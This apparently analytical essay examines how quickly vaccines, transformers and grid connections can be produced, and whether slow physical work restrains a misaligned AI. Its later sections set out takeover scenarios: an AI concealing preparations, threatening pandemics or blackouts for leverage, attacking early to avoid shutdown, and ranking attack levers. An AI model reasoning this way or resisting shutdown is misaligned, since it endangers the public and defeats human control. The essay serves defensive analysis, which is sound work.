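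Ebola spreads more slowly than COVID-19, mainly through contact with the body fluids of people who are ill or have died. Bundibugyo had killed more than 1,700 people in the country by August 4 (Ireland, 2026, *Health Canada authorizes Moderna clinical trial for new Ebola vaccine candidate*). Gavi reports more than 5,300 deaths by November 7, and the total reached 6,082 by November 29. People died at a fairly steady rate of 36 to 38 a day both before and after November 7, so the outbreak was neither growing exponentially nor coming under control. The total doubled about every 64 days on average between August 4 and November 29, but that figure describes the period poorly because the daily rate was steady.

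The 100-day clock also leaves out the time before the declaration. CEPI estimates that the first case came about three months before the first report to WHO in the 2014 Ebola outbreak, a month before the first report of COVID-19, and less than two weeks before the first report of Bundibugyo. If infections double every five days, a month's delay allows six more doublings, so the response starts with 64 times as many infections. Finding such an outbreak a month earlier would do as much good as finishing the vaccine a month sooner.

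### Which stage sets the pace

Before authorization, the slowest stage is now testing the vaccine in people. Faster design would save almost no time, as Esvelt argued, and the Serum Institute has shown that trial doses can be made in two weeks. AI may shorten the paperwork and analysis around trials, but the immune system still takes two to three weeks to respond fully, and an efficacy trial can't produce a result until enough participants have been infected.

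Administration, as well as biology, takes up time in the trial stage. Much of the 129 days between Oxford's first volunteer and the vaccine's entry into Tumaini went on preparing the trial, getting approvals and choosing which vaccines to include. After WHO's experts recommended the vaccine, another 26 days passed before the first participant received it. Ready-made trial plans could probably save several weeks. But however good the plans are, it is hard to follow patients and their contacts during an outbreak in a conflict zone, as in eastern Congo.

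After authorization, the pace depends on how many people need the vaccine. A few hundred thousand doses can do much to contain an outbreak through ring vaccination, but a pandemic calls for billions. If the COVID-19 vaccines had been authorized on day 100 and the rollout had still taken 394 days, half of the world's people would have completed their first course on day 494 instead of day 720. Cutting development time by more than two-thirds would have shortened the whole cycle by less than a third. Even day 494 may be optimistic, because manufacturers used the months of trials in 2020 to expand production and would have had less time to do so with a faster authorization.

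### What a 100-day vaccine would change

*100-Day Mission for Future Pandemic Vaccines* (Hernandez-Ruiz, Lopatynsky-Reyes and colleagues, 2025) cites a model in which a COVID-19 vaccine on a 100-day schedule prevents 8.3 million more deaths, mostly in low- and middle-income countries. Adding investment in factories and health systems raises the figure to 11 million. The model assumes that countries also restrict contact between people effectively, so the vaccine alone would not achieve these results.

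The benefit would be greatest for a disease that spreads at a moderate pace. With a 20-day doubling time, an outbreak that would reach 8 million infections by day 326 has only 3,200 by day 100, few enough for ring vaccination to have a good chance of stopping it. Bundibugyo also spread slowly enough for a 100-day vaccine to matter. At the steady rate since August, roughly 3,600 of the 6,082 deaths, more than half, came after day 100, though even an effective vaccine could not have prevented all of them.

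If infections double every five days and nothing slows the spread, 105 million people will have been infected by the time a vaccine is authorized on day 100. Even if everyone could be vaccinated that day and protection took two weeks to develop, infections could grow another sevenfold before people were protected. Until then, people would have to hold the disease back in other ways, with masks, cleaner air or vaccines already in reserve.

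Deliberate attacks could make the 100-day target harder to meet as well as less useful. The plan works best when the new pathogen resembles one that researchers have already studied, and an attacker has no reason to choose such a pathogen. For a virus with no close relative among the prototypes, developers would have to start with basic design and animal studies, and even an efficient response would probably take 200 days or more. At a five-day doubling time, 200 days allows 40 doublings, far more than it takes to infect everyone.

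## How far AI can shorten physical defense

The earlier formula for the length of a defense cycle, *T*/*k* + *W*, is a version of Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation that they can share. Let *f* be the fraction of the original time that AI can speed up, and *s* the number of times faster that part becomes. The whole cycle then speeds up by a factor of

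1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

The average wait for a power transformer in 2025 was 128 weeks. If design and paperwork take a quarter of that time and AI does them ten times faster, the wait falls to about 99 weeks, a speedup of 1/(0.75 + 0.025), or 1.29. The table also includes the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, on the generous assumption that AI can speed up everything before the first injection, including making the trial doses.

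| Cycle | Part that AI speeds up | Original length | Part done 10 times faster | Part done instantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, order to delivery | 32 weeks | 128 weeks | 99 weeks | 96 weeks |
| Vaccine, genome to authorization | 103 days | 326 days | 233 days | 223 days |
| Vaccine, genome to half of the world's people | 103 days | 720 days | 627 days | 617 days |

These figures may be too pessimistic, because they hold the rest of the cycle fixed, while AI might replace a slow test with a calculation. They can also be too optimistic, because the 99 weeks assume that only one buyer prepares orders faster. If every buyer prepared orders ten times faster, each would join the queue 29 weeks sooner and find it 29 weeks longer. Factories already at full capacity would finish the same number of transformers each month, so on average buyers would get them no earlier.

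### Why the slow steps are slow

How much AI can help therefore depends on the cause of each delay as well as on how much thinking the step involves.

| Cause of delay | Example | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or biological process | Drying a transformer's insulation, or waiting for an immune response | Fewer failed attempts, and simulation in place of some tests |
| Queue for scarce capacity | Waiting for a factory slot | More output from existing plants, and later more plants |
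| Rules and approvals | A regulator's review of trial results | Faster preparation and reading of documents |
| Coordination | Finding trial volunteers, or agreeing to share blood samples | Faster searching, drafting and scheduling |

AI cannot make water leave a transformer's thick insulation faster, but it might help workers dry the insulation properly the first time. The average time saved would probably be small. If one transformer in ten failed its final test and needed 12 more weeks of work, eliminating every failure would save an average of 1.2 weeks per transformer.

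Queues offer more room for improvement. If design takes 32 of the 128 weeks and construction takes a year, the other 44 are waiting time. If better scheduling raised a factory's output by 10 percent while orders kept arriving at the old rate, the factory would work off about five weeks of its backlog each year and need more than eight years to clear it. Doubling output would clear it in under a year, but that would require more workers, more steel and probably more buildings.

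AI can prepare a regulatory application overnight, but only the regulator can decide to accept less evidence. Coordination has a similar limit. During the Bundibugyo outbreak, laboratories lost time arranging to send blood samples across borders. AI could draft an agreement to share samples in minutes, but officials on both sides would still have to sign it.

Sean Lavelle, a U.S. Navy engineering officer, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that once AI makes intelligence plentiful, laboratories, production lines and test ranges will be scarce. He concludes that a country should build them before the AI arrives. He also suggests that the military steadily buy cheaper, shorter-lived equipment so that factories stay busy and can switch to a new design. The same reasoning would favor a standing order for electrical transformers over a rush order after an attack.

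### Replacing tests with simulation

The best-known case for large gains is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei asks how much additional intelligence helps when something else is scarce. Extra pilots, for example, do little for an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics. He regards only the last as absolute. He expects AI to find ways around many of the others over time, for instance by developing laboratory methods that replace some animal experiments.

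AlphaFold is a precedent for turning slow physical work into calculation. Before it, biologists needed laboratory experiments to find a protein's shape with much accuracy. Generous and colleagues estimate that at the rate of progress from 1994 to 2016, computer predictions would not have matched AlphaFold's accuracy until the 2070s. In the earlier formula, AlphaFold moved work from *W* to *T*.

Amodei predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. His main reason is that most progress in biology comes from a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, made by a small number of exceptional researchers, so more talent should produce more discoveries. He is very skeptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and some can't start until others have produced results.

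But making ten times as many discoveries a year doesn't mean getting one particular vaccine in a tenth of the time. Many projects can run side by side, but a defender in an emergency is waiting for a specific one. Amodei himself forecasts that a drug will still take about a year from start to finish.

Amodei also argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit, while very effective treatments move faster. The mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 won approval in nine months, and he thinks two would arguably have been enough. Nine months is about the time from Moderna's first volunteer to its authorization. If the two months also start with the first volunteer, they would have ended before Moderna's Phase 3 trial began, so regulators would have had to decide without Phase 3 results, as China and Russia did.

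In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes more specific changes. He says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and warns that a surge of AI-designed drugs will overwhelm it. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept simulation or analysis in place of certain tests, so that they can switch as soon as the methods work. His examples include predicting toxicity without testing several animal species, choosing doses by computer model, and building a comparison group from existing data so that a trial needs fewer participants. Another is the surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome doctors care about.

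In a pandemic, the most useful of these would be a reliable surrogate endpoint, such as the immune markers in the 100-day vaccine plan. A comparison group built from old records is a poor guide to a vaccine's effect because the risk of infection can change from week to week.

### Rentosertib

The drug rentosertib is a useful test of how far faster design speeds up the rest of the cycle. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. On September 9, 2026, the company announced that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase 3 trial, which it called the world's first for a drug from generative AI (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

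The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that Insilico's fastest projects have gone from nothing to a candidate drug in 9 to 18 months. "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic," he told reporters, according to Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*. Insilico's plan for the rest of the journey looks like this:

| Step | Planned dates | Months |
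|---|---|---|
| Recruit 320 patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 |
| Finish treatment and analyze the results | November 2028 to December 2029 | 13 |
| Prepare the application | December 2029 to March 2030 | 3 |
| Regulator's review | March to September 2030 | 6 |

Approval would come almost 11 years after Insilico identified the protein at the end of 2019. Even if discovery took 18 months, it would account for only 14 percent of that time, so making it instant would hardly change the approval date.

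Each patient takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks because the disease progresses slowly. AI-assisted design has not shortened this period. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports a Phase 3 trial of another company's drug for the same disease that also measured lung capacity after 52 weeks.

Recruitment is the longest step, and it is a problem of coordination rather than biology. Insilico expects to need about 50 hospitals or clinics, so each would enroll one patient roughly every four months. AI that searched medical records for suitable patients might speed this up a lot. Halving the recruitment time would save 13 months, which is more than would be saved by eliminating both the preparation and the review of the application.

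A more effective drug would also shorten trials, as Amodei suggests. A trial of a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients, by a standard statistical rule. Insilico would then need 80 people, whom it could recruit in six and a half months at the planned pace, shortening the whole plan from 48 months to about 28. The year of treatment would then be the longest part.

A shorter treatment period is harder to justify. Insilico Medicine (2026) reported in July that patients taking 60 milligrams a day in an earlier, smaller trial gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity in 12 weeks. If regulators accepted a 12-week result, the trial would be 40 weeks shorter, but they would not know whether the improvement lasts.

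Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico also decided to skip a mid-stage trial in China and go straight to Phase 3, which saved time but had little to do with AI.

A pandemic vaccine would move much faster than rentosertib has, because governments would pay for speed and volunteers would be easier to find. Rentosertib is better evidence about ordinary drug development, where AI has shortened the search for a molecule but not most of the later stages.

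### Faster studies for the power grid

Before a new power station can connect to the grid, engineers have to check that it won't overload lines or destabilize the network. This is mostly calculation, so AI and better software should speed it up. Enverus' *Accelerate Interconnection* says that the company's software took about 10 days to reproduce a manual study that had taken nearly two years, a roughly 70-fold speedup. But Enverus sells the software, and repeating a finished study is easier than doing a new one because somebody has already collected the data and settled which projects to include.

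At PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, the main studies for one group of projects took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days in three successive phases, or 455 days in all (*Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics*, 2026). If software cut each phase to 10 days, developers would save about 14 months. A power station that now takes five years from application to operation would then take 46 months, a speedup of 1.3. Construction still takes years. Some projects that PJM moved ahead of its new study process should come online only by 2030 or 2031, according to POWER magazine.

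PJM's queue of proposed projects had shrunk from 424 gigawatts to 31 by June 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), but AI has contributed little to the drop so far. PJM had started to require deposits and proof of progress, which drove out speculative projects. It also credits automation and extra staff with reducing the backlog. PJM is working with Google and Tapestry on AI tools meant to process applications faster, but it has not yet shown how much time they save. The neighboring operator, MISO, has adopted automation along with caps on its queue and other reforms, but its queue still grew by 12 percent between 2023 and 2026.

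### Robots and the limit on physical work

Robots could in principle remove much of the limit by winding coils, building factories and making more robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that AI able to do people's cognitive work could also control robots, which would end the shortage of workers that now limits how many factories are worth building. Using U.S. data on what 402 industries buy from one another, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. The calculation assumes no new technology, and it supports the idea that industry could grow as rapidly as Buterin hopes for defense.

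The transition to that economy would be slower. Binder expects that, starting from today's factories, total output would take several years to double and electricity generation about four. Robots and machine tools would be scarce at first, and investors would bid up the price of machinery and construction. Doubling electricity generation would also require many transformers, so a utility might have to wait longer to replace a damaged one in the early years of an industrial boom.

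Estimates of robot production depend on how easily existing factories can switch. In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), Todd calculated that converted car plants could make about a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. The world makes about 135 billion kilograms of cars a year, and a robot weighs about 80 kilograms, so half of that capacity would produce about 840 million robots. Without the car plants, production starting at 10,000 a year and doubling annually would take 17 years to reach a billion. Todd guesses that help from superintelligence could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than in the past.

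In the LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up*, Kokotajlo offers the Second World War as a comparison. He roughly estimates that combat aircraft production rose about tenfold in one or two years and then doubled every year.

Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly from a small base. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to the Russian news site Infox.ru (2026). Counts for the first half of the year vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives 22,000 from Counterpoint, almost four times as many as a year earlier, and 19,100 from another firm. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports an industry official's count of more than 40,000 from China alone.

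Counterpoint's third-quarter figure implies about 64,000 robots a year. Manufacturers would need about seven years to reach 10 million a year if production doubled annually, under four if it kept quadrupling, and five or six if it followed Kokotajlo's wartime pattern.

Shipments are also a poor measure of useful work. Liao describes manufacturers putting the robots on trial factory lines. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that robots' hands are still far worse than human hands, and that a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is not worth buying. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with full human abilities to a fleet of 100 million or more. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, thinks the control software is the bigger obstacle. If she is right, a software update could make many existing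 robots useful at once.

Robots with narrow skills could help defenders. A machine that could only wind coils would help transformer manufacturers, who struggle to find people with that skill. Cotra and Lee also discuss AI that directs unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces, which Lee thinks could be possible a decade or more before robots match people. A novice guided this way might be useful in a transformer factory much sooner than a robot. But neither the robot nor the novice would increase the supply of the special steel that transformers need.

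Whether any of this arrives in time depends on when AI becomes dangerous. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI had already created serious risks to computer security, and that biological risks might soon follow. If he is right, the danger will come before large numbers of capable robots do. Building new factories would add further delay. Todd notes that Tesla can build a very large factory in about two years. If a transformer plant took as long, and its first transformer took another year, that transformer would arrive three years after the decision to build, compared with two and a half years for one ordered from an existing factory. For the first few years, robots would therefore help mainly by adding shifts at existing plants.

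### How to tell whether whole cycles are getting shorter

Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process can save no more time than that part takes. If design and paperwork make up a quarter of the average 128-week wait for a transformer, AI cannot bring the average below 96 weeks by speeding them up alone. An average of 70 weeks would mean that the queue or the construction had also become shorter. Similarly, Pfizer's vaccine spent 223 days in human trials and review, so a comparable vaccine authorized 150 days after the genome was published would have needed shorter trials or review.

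A shorter cycle alone would not prove that AI was responsible. Transformer queues also shrink when demand falls, and PJM's interconnection queue shrank after a rule change. Researchers would need to compare similar factories that adopt AI at different times, measuring the machines delivered per worker and per month as well as quoted lead times. PJM could publish the time from application to first power alongside its study times, and compare projects processed with and without the new tools under the same rules. For drugs, the comparison has to include every AI-designed candidate from the day work on it began. Otherwise, a few quick approvals would hide the candidates that failed after years of trials.

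Emergency drills could produce evidence sooner. Two teams, one with AI and one without, could respond to the same simulated loss of a transformer, from the first alarm to a working replacement, using a real spare, real transport permits and real crews. If the team with AI finished its plans in an hour but restored power on the same day as the other team, AI would have shortened only the planning.

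## Whether slow physical work also holds back a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI that plans an attack may have to wait for equipment, just as an AI that plans a repair in an hour still has to wait for a crane. In the formula *T*/*k* + *W*, the attacker also has a *W*, which is the wait for any laboratories, factories and machines it needs and does not yet have.

### The symmetry argument

The attacker's wait gives defenders time to finish their protections, which is why a six-month lag did not worry Davidson. It also gives them more time to notice the attacker's preparations. If each month of preparation carries a 5 percent chance of discovery, a six-month project has a 26 percent chance of being discovered, and a four-year project has a 91 percent chance.

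Slow construction also limits how fast a misaligned AI can grow. Better software still needs power, cooling and data centers, as *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out, and these expand at the pace of construction. In the paper's illustrative model, usable computing capacity grows at a rate of 0.25 per year, so it doubles every 2.8 years. CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge* estimates that each new megawatt takes about 5 person-years of skilled labor for the data center and 6 for the power generation. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data center and its power generation would take about 11,000 person-years.

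A misaligned AI could not do that much building in secret without a large workforce of robots. But it might not need secrecy, because companies already want to build data centers for their own reasons.

### Where the symmetry fails

The argument works best when the attacker has to build something comparable to what the defenders build, but attackers often don't have to. A large transformer takes about a year to make, but an attacker can ruin one in minutes without steel, copper or a factory slot. An attacker who works through a plant's computers needs even less equipment, though digital attacks have rarely destroyed heavy machinery.

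The difference is larger for pathogens because they spread by themselves, as Amodei noted, while defenders have to protect each person at risk. Doubling the number of people at risk doubles the defenders' work without adding to the attacker's.

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman expects an AI with a great deal of thinking power and little physical equipment to favor methods that need little of it. He says that biological weapons depend less on large amounts of equipment than any other weapon of mass destruction. He also says that the Soviet biological weapons program employed about 50,000 people and did not develop very much with the technology of its day. If missing knowledge was the main obstacle, capable AI could remove it. But the program's large staff did not guarantee success, and someone would still have to do laboratory work that takes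 time and can fail.

Attackers can also skip steps that defenders cannot, such as the trials and review that took up most of the time before Britain authorized Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) note in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* that a defensive AI would have to obey the law, while a hostile one could steal money and break into computers. They add that defenders have advantages a hostile AI lacks, such as public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities.

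Secrecy may matter most. Suppose an attacker needs 18 months to prepare, and defenders need 12 months to protect themselves but start only when they notice the preparations. The defenders will be ready in time only if they notice within the first six months.

| Defenders notice in | Protection is ready in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Month 12 | Ready six months before the attack |
| Month 6 | Month 18 | Ready just in time |
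| Month 12 | Month 24 | Exposed for six months |
| Month 18, when the attack begins | Month 30 | Exposed for a year |

The defenders work faster than the attacker, but they are too late if they notice after month 6. This is Schwartau's rule again, with the attacker's preparation time in place of *P*. Speeding up both sides equally hurts the defenders unless detection speeds up too. If robots halved the physical work, the attacker would need nine months and the defenders six, so they would have to notice within three months instead of six.

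How long an attacker can stay hidden depends on what it is building. A small laboratory is easier to conceal than a factory, so secrecy helps most with pathogens, which also require the least building. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, Clymer (2025) imagines a more ambitious attack, in which an AI prepares hidden industrial bases and recruits human collaborators before it causes a global collapse. Clymer calls the story neither a prediction nor pure fantasy.

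### What the AI needs to keep running

Without those bases, Clymer's AI would be lost along with everyone else. Data centers use a lot of electricity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that companies connect them to the grid, build power plants for them, or do both, and that backup power usually runs on diesel. Backup generators can keep a data center running through a short blackout, but in a long one somebody has to keep delivering fuel.

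Chips also wear out. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that the processors that run AI last about five to seven years. If they last six years and their ages are evenly spread, an AI that lost its supply of new chips would lose a sixth of its hardware in the first year and half within three years. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that two chip designers may depend on the same foundry, so switching from one to the other might not help.

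The AI also needs people. In the interview with Lee, Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Automation is reducing the number in some places. IT Brew's *How automation is changing the human element in data centers* (2026) quotes an executive who expects software to take over repetitive jobs such as rebooting systems, leaving people to handle the unusual cases. But the AI would still depend on people even if a data center needed a technician only once a month.

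An AI Impacts post concludes from facts like these that an AI that killed everyone today would probably be killing itself. It could learn to run power stations and chip factories first, but people would spot that much more easily than a hidden goal. A commenter objects that the post overstates the difficulty by ignoring obvious partial solutions, which an AI that badly wanted to survive would look for.

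The argument also applies only to an AI with long-term goals. AI Impacts replies that an AI without such goals would have less reason to seek power, but concedes that people sometimes kill others and themselves, and that an AI might do the same. Dependence is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI would deliberately wipe out humanity soon, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would do serious harm.

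### When AI could do without people

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), a post for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if all humans suddenly died. It would have to maintain its power supply and buildings, and eventually mine materials and make its own chips. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. In the Cotra and Lee interview, Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

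Lee and Cotra disagree partly about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of workers know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra answers that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on these tasks, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks AI might skip robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines, which would remove much of the physical delay. Lee suspects that such machines would take decades to develop.

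Self-sufficiency comes in degrees. In the terms of a later Planned Obsolescence post, machines reach "adequacy" when they can first produce anything at all without people, and "parity" when losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people. Cotra warns that adequacy could pass unnoticed, because nobody hands over a job to machines that can barely do it.

An AI that needed only a few thousand people could coerce or bribe them, but one that needed tens of millions would have to control something closer to a whole society. Lee does not think thousands would be enough, because the work is spread around the world and someone has to be on site, for example at a mine in Chile that supplies something essential.

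*AI 2027* describes a misaligned AI that at first depends on people. In late 2027 it might be able to launch a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it works within existing institutions. During 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones, where the AI directs human workers through phones and glasses. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. The AI attacks only in mid-2030, about two and a half years after the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control. In the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo agrees that real events would probably be messier.

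In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, slow physical work delays the AI's attack by years, but the delay doesn't help the defenders. The AI builds its factories in full view, and investors and governments help because they think it is on their side. According to the symmetry argument, slow physical work gives defenders time to notice an attack, but seeing the factories doesn't help people who misunderstand what they are for.

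In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND similarly argues that an AI would have to be able to carry on without people to cause extinction, because it would still have to kill scattered survivors after society collapsed. It would also need the goal of extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, and the ability to win human help and stay hidden. His team tested the hypothesis that AI is not conclusively an extinction threat by trying to work out in detail how AI could kill everyone, and concluded that this would be very hard but not impossible. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, replies that an AI already in control would have no deadline and could make people do the work. If so, people could stand in for robots, at least for a time.

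### Threats and limited damage

An AI that still needs the economy may gain by threatening to destroy it. Shulman imagines people who discover that their AI systems are hostile and consider destroying the server farms. If the AI could credibly threaten to kill most of the population, they might hesitate, and it could use the delay to build robots and factories that no longer depended on people. Patel objects that governments would surely fight rather than lose power forever. Shulman answers that they would be weighing certain death now against promises that might be true.

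The threat is less convincing if the AI would die too. Shulman expects this to restrain an AI less than it restrains a state, since an AI may not care about individual copies as long as some survive with the means to rebuild. The survivors would need what he calls a seed, compact equipment from which an AI could regrow a whole industrial economy. He describes this as a very extreme technological demand. Until such equipment exists, an AI that carried out its threat would probably ruin itself, so people might refuse to give in.

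But an AI that expects to be shut down has little to lose. Otto and SammyDMartin argue that such an AI might attack early despite poor odds. Suppose it puts its chance of success at 2 percent now and 30 percent in two years, but sees only a 5 percent chance that its developer will keep it running that long. Waiting then gives it a 1.5 percent chance overall, so it does better by attacking at once. This is a practical worry because developers often replace models. Otto and SammyDMartin also suggest that an AI might attack early because it overestimates its abilities.

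A misaligned AI could avoid some of the harm to itself by limiting the damage it causes. A blackout in one region leaves data centers elsewhere running, and a short one may end before local data centers run out of diesel. Either could show that a larger threat was real, but it would also alert the defenders and prompt them to start responding. Large server farms are few and easy to identify, as Shulman notes, so people would know where to look for the AI's hardware.

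Limited damage also achieves less for a misaligned AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat a claim of severe disruption as much weaker than one of extinction or permanent loss of control, and ask for separate evidence for each step between them. For blackmail, that means evidence that people would give in and keep giving in after crews have restored the power. Organizations sometimes pay ransomware attackers, but a payment is far less than a permanent surrender.

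### Four levers compared

How attractive an attack is to a misaligned AI depends on how fast the harm spreads, how long people take to repair it, what the attack requires, and whether the AI would survive the consequences.

| Lever | Spread of harm | Repair | What the attack requires | Effect on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | Days to months, without further effort | 326 days to the first authorized COVID-19 vaccine, 720 to reach half of the world | Mostly expertise, plus laboratory work | Hardware unharmed, but it fails later if too many workers die |
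| Grid | Seconds to minutes, within connected areas | Usually hours or days for customers, and more than two years for a new transformer | Access to equipment or control systems at many sites | Loses power in the affected area once backup fuel runs out |
| Chip production | Months, as stocks run down | Days to months for a damaged fab, years for a new one | Serious damage to large plants | Keeps running, but cannot replace worn-out chips |
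| Industrial equipment | Seconds to hours, usually at one site | Hours if staff can run it by hand, and more than five years for a large turbine | Preparation for each site, and a way past physical safeguards | Mostly unharmed, unless it loses fuel or power |

The harm from an attack depends on how many people it affects as well as how long repairs take. Large gas turbines are among the slowest equipment to replace, but losing one usually affects a single site, and the rest of the grid can often make up for it. Suppose losing a turbine leaves 10,000 people short of power for five years, while another attack cuts off 100 million people for two weeks. The turbine loss causes 50,000 person-years of shortage and the blackout causes about 3.8 million, even though the turbine shortage lasts 130 times as long.

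Chip production is also slow to restore, but attacking it would give an AI little leverage. Existing phones and computers would keep working, so people would have months to adapt, while the AI's own hardware wore out. An attack on the power grid would cause harm much faster. A regional attack could help an AI frighten the people there, but a worldwide grid collapse would destroy the AI along with its victims.

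Pathogens are the most dangerous of the four because they spread without further effort from the attacker, the response is slow, and the attack depends more on knowledge than on machines. Otto and SammyDMartin likewise rate biology as strongly favoring offense and computer security as moderately favoring it, though they call their ratings speculative.

An AI that caused a pandemic would have trouble surviving without the people it depends on. Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. Humanity would not be extinct, but the survivors would number far fewer than the tens of millions of people Cotra thinks today's AI needs. Even a 99 percent death rate, which would leave about 80 million people, would scatter the survivors and kill most people with essential skills. For now, threatening a pandemic would be more useful to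 an AI with long-term goals than causing one, though a reckless AI, or one about to lose everything, might cause one anyway.

### What would change the ranking

The danger from pathogens would rise most if AI became less dependent on people. Cotra wants researchers to map everything that goes into making and running AI, count the people each step needs, and track the total over time. If that total fell from tens of millions to a few thousand, most of the restraint on a misaligned AI would be gone. Grid attacks would also become more attractive if the AI had its own power stations, as would attacks on chip production if it had its own fabs.

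Robots are the easiest part to measure. Cotra would watch the quality of robotic hands and the number of humanoid robots, while Lee would pay particular attention to cost and ease of repair. Lee expects specialized machines to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and people to do the rest. If robotics advances quickly but manufacturers build few humanoids, he would see that as a sign that people are still hard to replace.

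The spread of on-site power could reduce AI's dependence on the grid sooner. Epoch AI cites the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which starts on its own gas-fired power and connects to the grid later. An AI in such a data center could outlast a regional blackout, although it would still need gas and spare parts.

Some evidence would point the other way. If trials showed that people with AI advice still failed at difficult laboratory work, that would suggest that making pathogens requires more than expertise, and that a misaligned AI would have a harder time using them. Better detection would also help defenders. Cotra suggests watching for steps toward self-sufficiency, since a misaligned AI would probably need them to attempt a takeover. In the invented timeline, noticing the preparations in month 5 instead of month 12 would let the defenders finish a month before the attack instead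 of six months after it.

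## How far stockpiles and standing protections can replace speed

Defenders who prepare before an attack need less warning of it. A utility that already owns a suitable spare transformer has to wait only for a railcar to move it, not for a factory to build one. Air filters already running in a building give the people inside some protection before anyone knows there is an outbreak. In Schwartau's rule, *P* > *D* + *R*, a stockpile shortens the reaction time *R*, while an installed protection lengthens the protection time *P*.

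### An example with spare transformers

Suppose an attack destroys 20 large transformers. Crews have eight compatible spares running after six weeks, and replacements for the other 12 arrive after 128 weeks, the average American wait in 2025. If each week without one transformer counts as one transformer-week, the loss without any spares is 20 × 128 = 2,560 transformer-weeks. With eight spares it is

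8 × 6 + 12 × 128 = 1,584,

or 38 percent less. Six weeks is realistic only if utilities have planned for it. PJM's *Spare Equipment Philosophy for Bulk Electric System Facilities & Interfaces* sets a target of 30 to 60 days for replacing a transformer, provided that the owner has adequate spares and has already chosen the main transport routes. Damaged foundations, firewalls or bridges would add to that.

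The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Transformer-weeks lost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| No spares | 2,560 | None |
| Eight compatible spares, all running after six weeks | 1,584 | 38 percent |
| Crews can install only one spare every four weeks | 1,696 | 34 percent |
| The attack also destroys four spares stored beside working transformers | 2,072 | 19 percent |
| Only three of the eight spares fit | 2,194 | 14 percent |
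| Twenty compatible spares | 120 | 95 percent |

Slow transport does little harm here because even the last of the eight spares is running by week 34, but a spare helps only if it fits.

The difference for customers can be larger than the difference in these totals. If the region can supply everyone with up to 12 transformers missing, eight compatible spares end the shortage after six weeks. If only three are compatible, 17 transformers are still missing, and rationing may continue until the new ones arrive.

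Compatibility can improve, but slowly. The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, interviewed one utility that took about 15 years to agree on a purchasing contract with fewer types of transformer (*DOE Could Better Support Industry Efforts to Ensure Adequate Transformer Reserves*, 2023). More adaptable transformers would also help. In March 2012, a government and industry project moved three prototype emergency transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them running in less than six days. ARPA-E (2026), the Department of Energy's agency for experimental technology, still wants to develop flexible designs.

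Transport matters more when many transformers fail at once. In April 2023, the American electrical industry had only 10 of the special railcars that carry the heaviest transformers. One utility that GAO visited owned two custom railcars, and both were out of service for repairs.

### Shared spares and a national reserve

American utilities share spares through several voluntary programs. GAO's membership figures date from late 2022 and early 2023.

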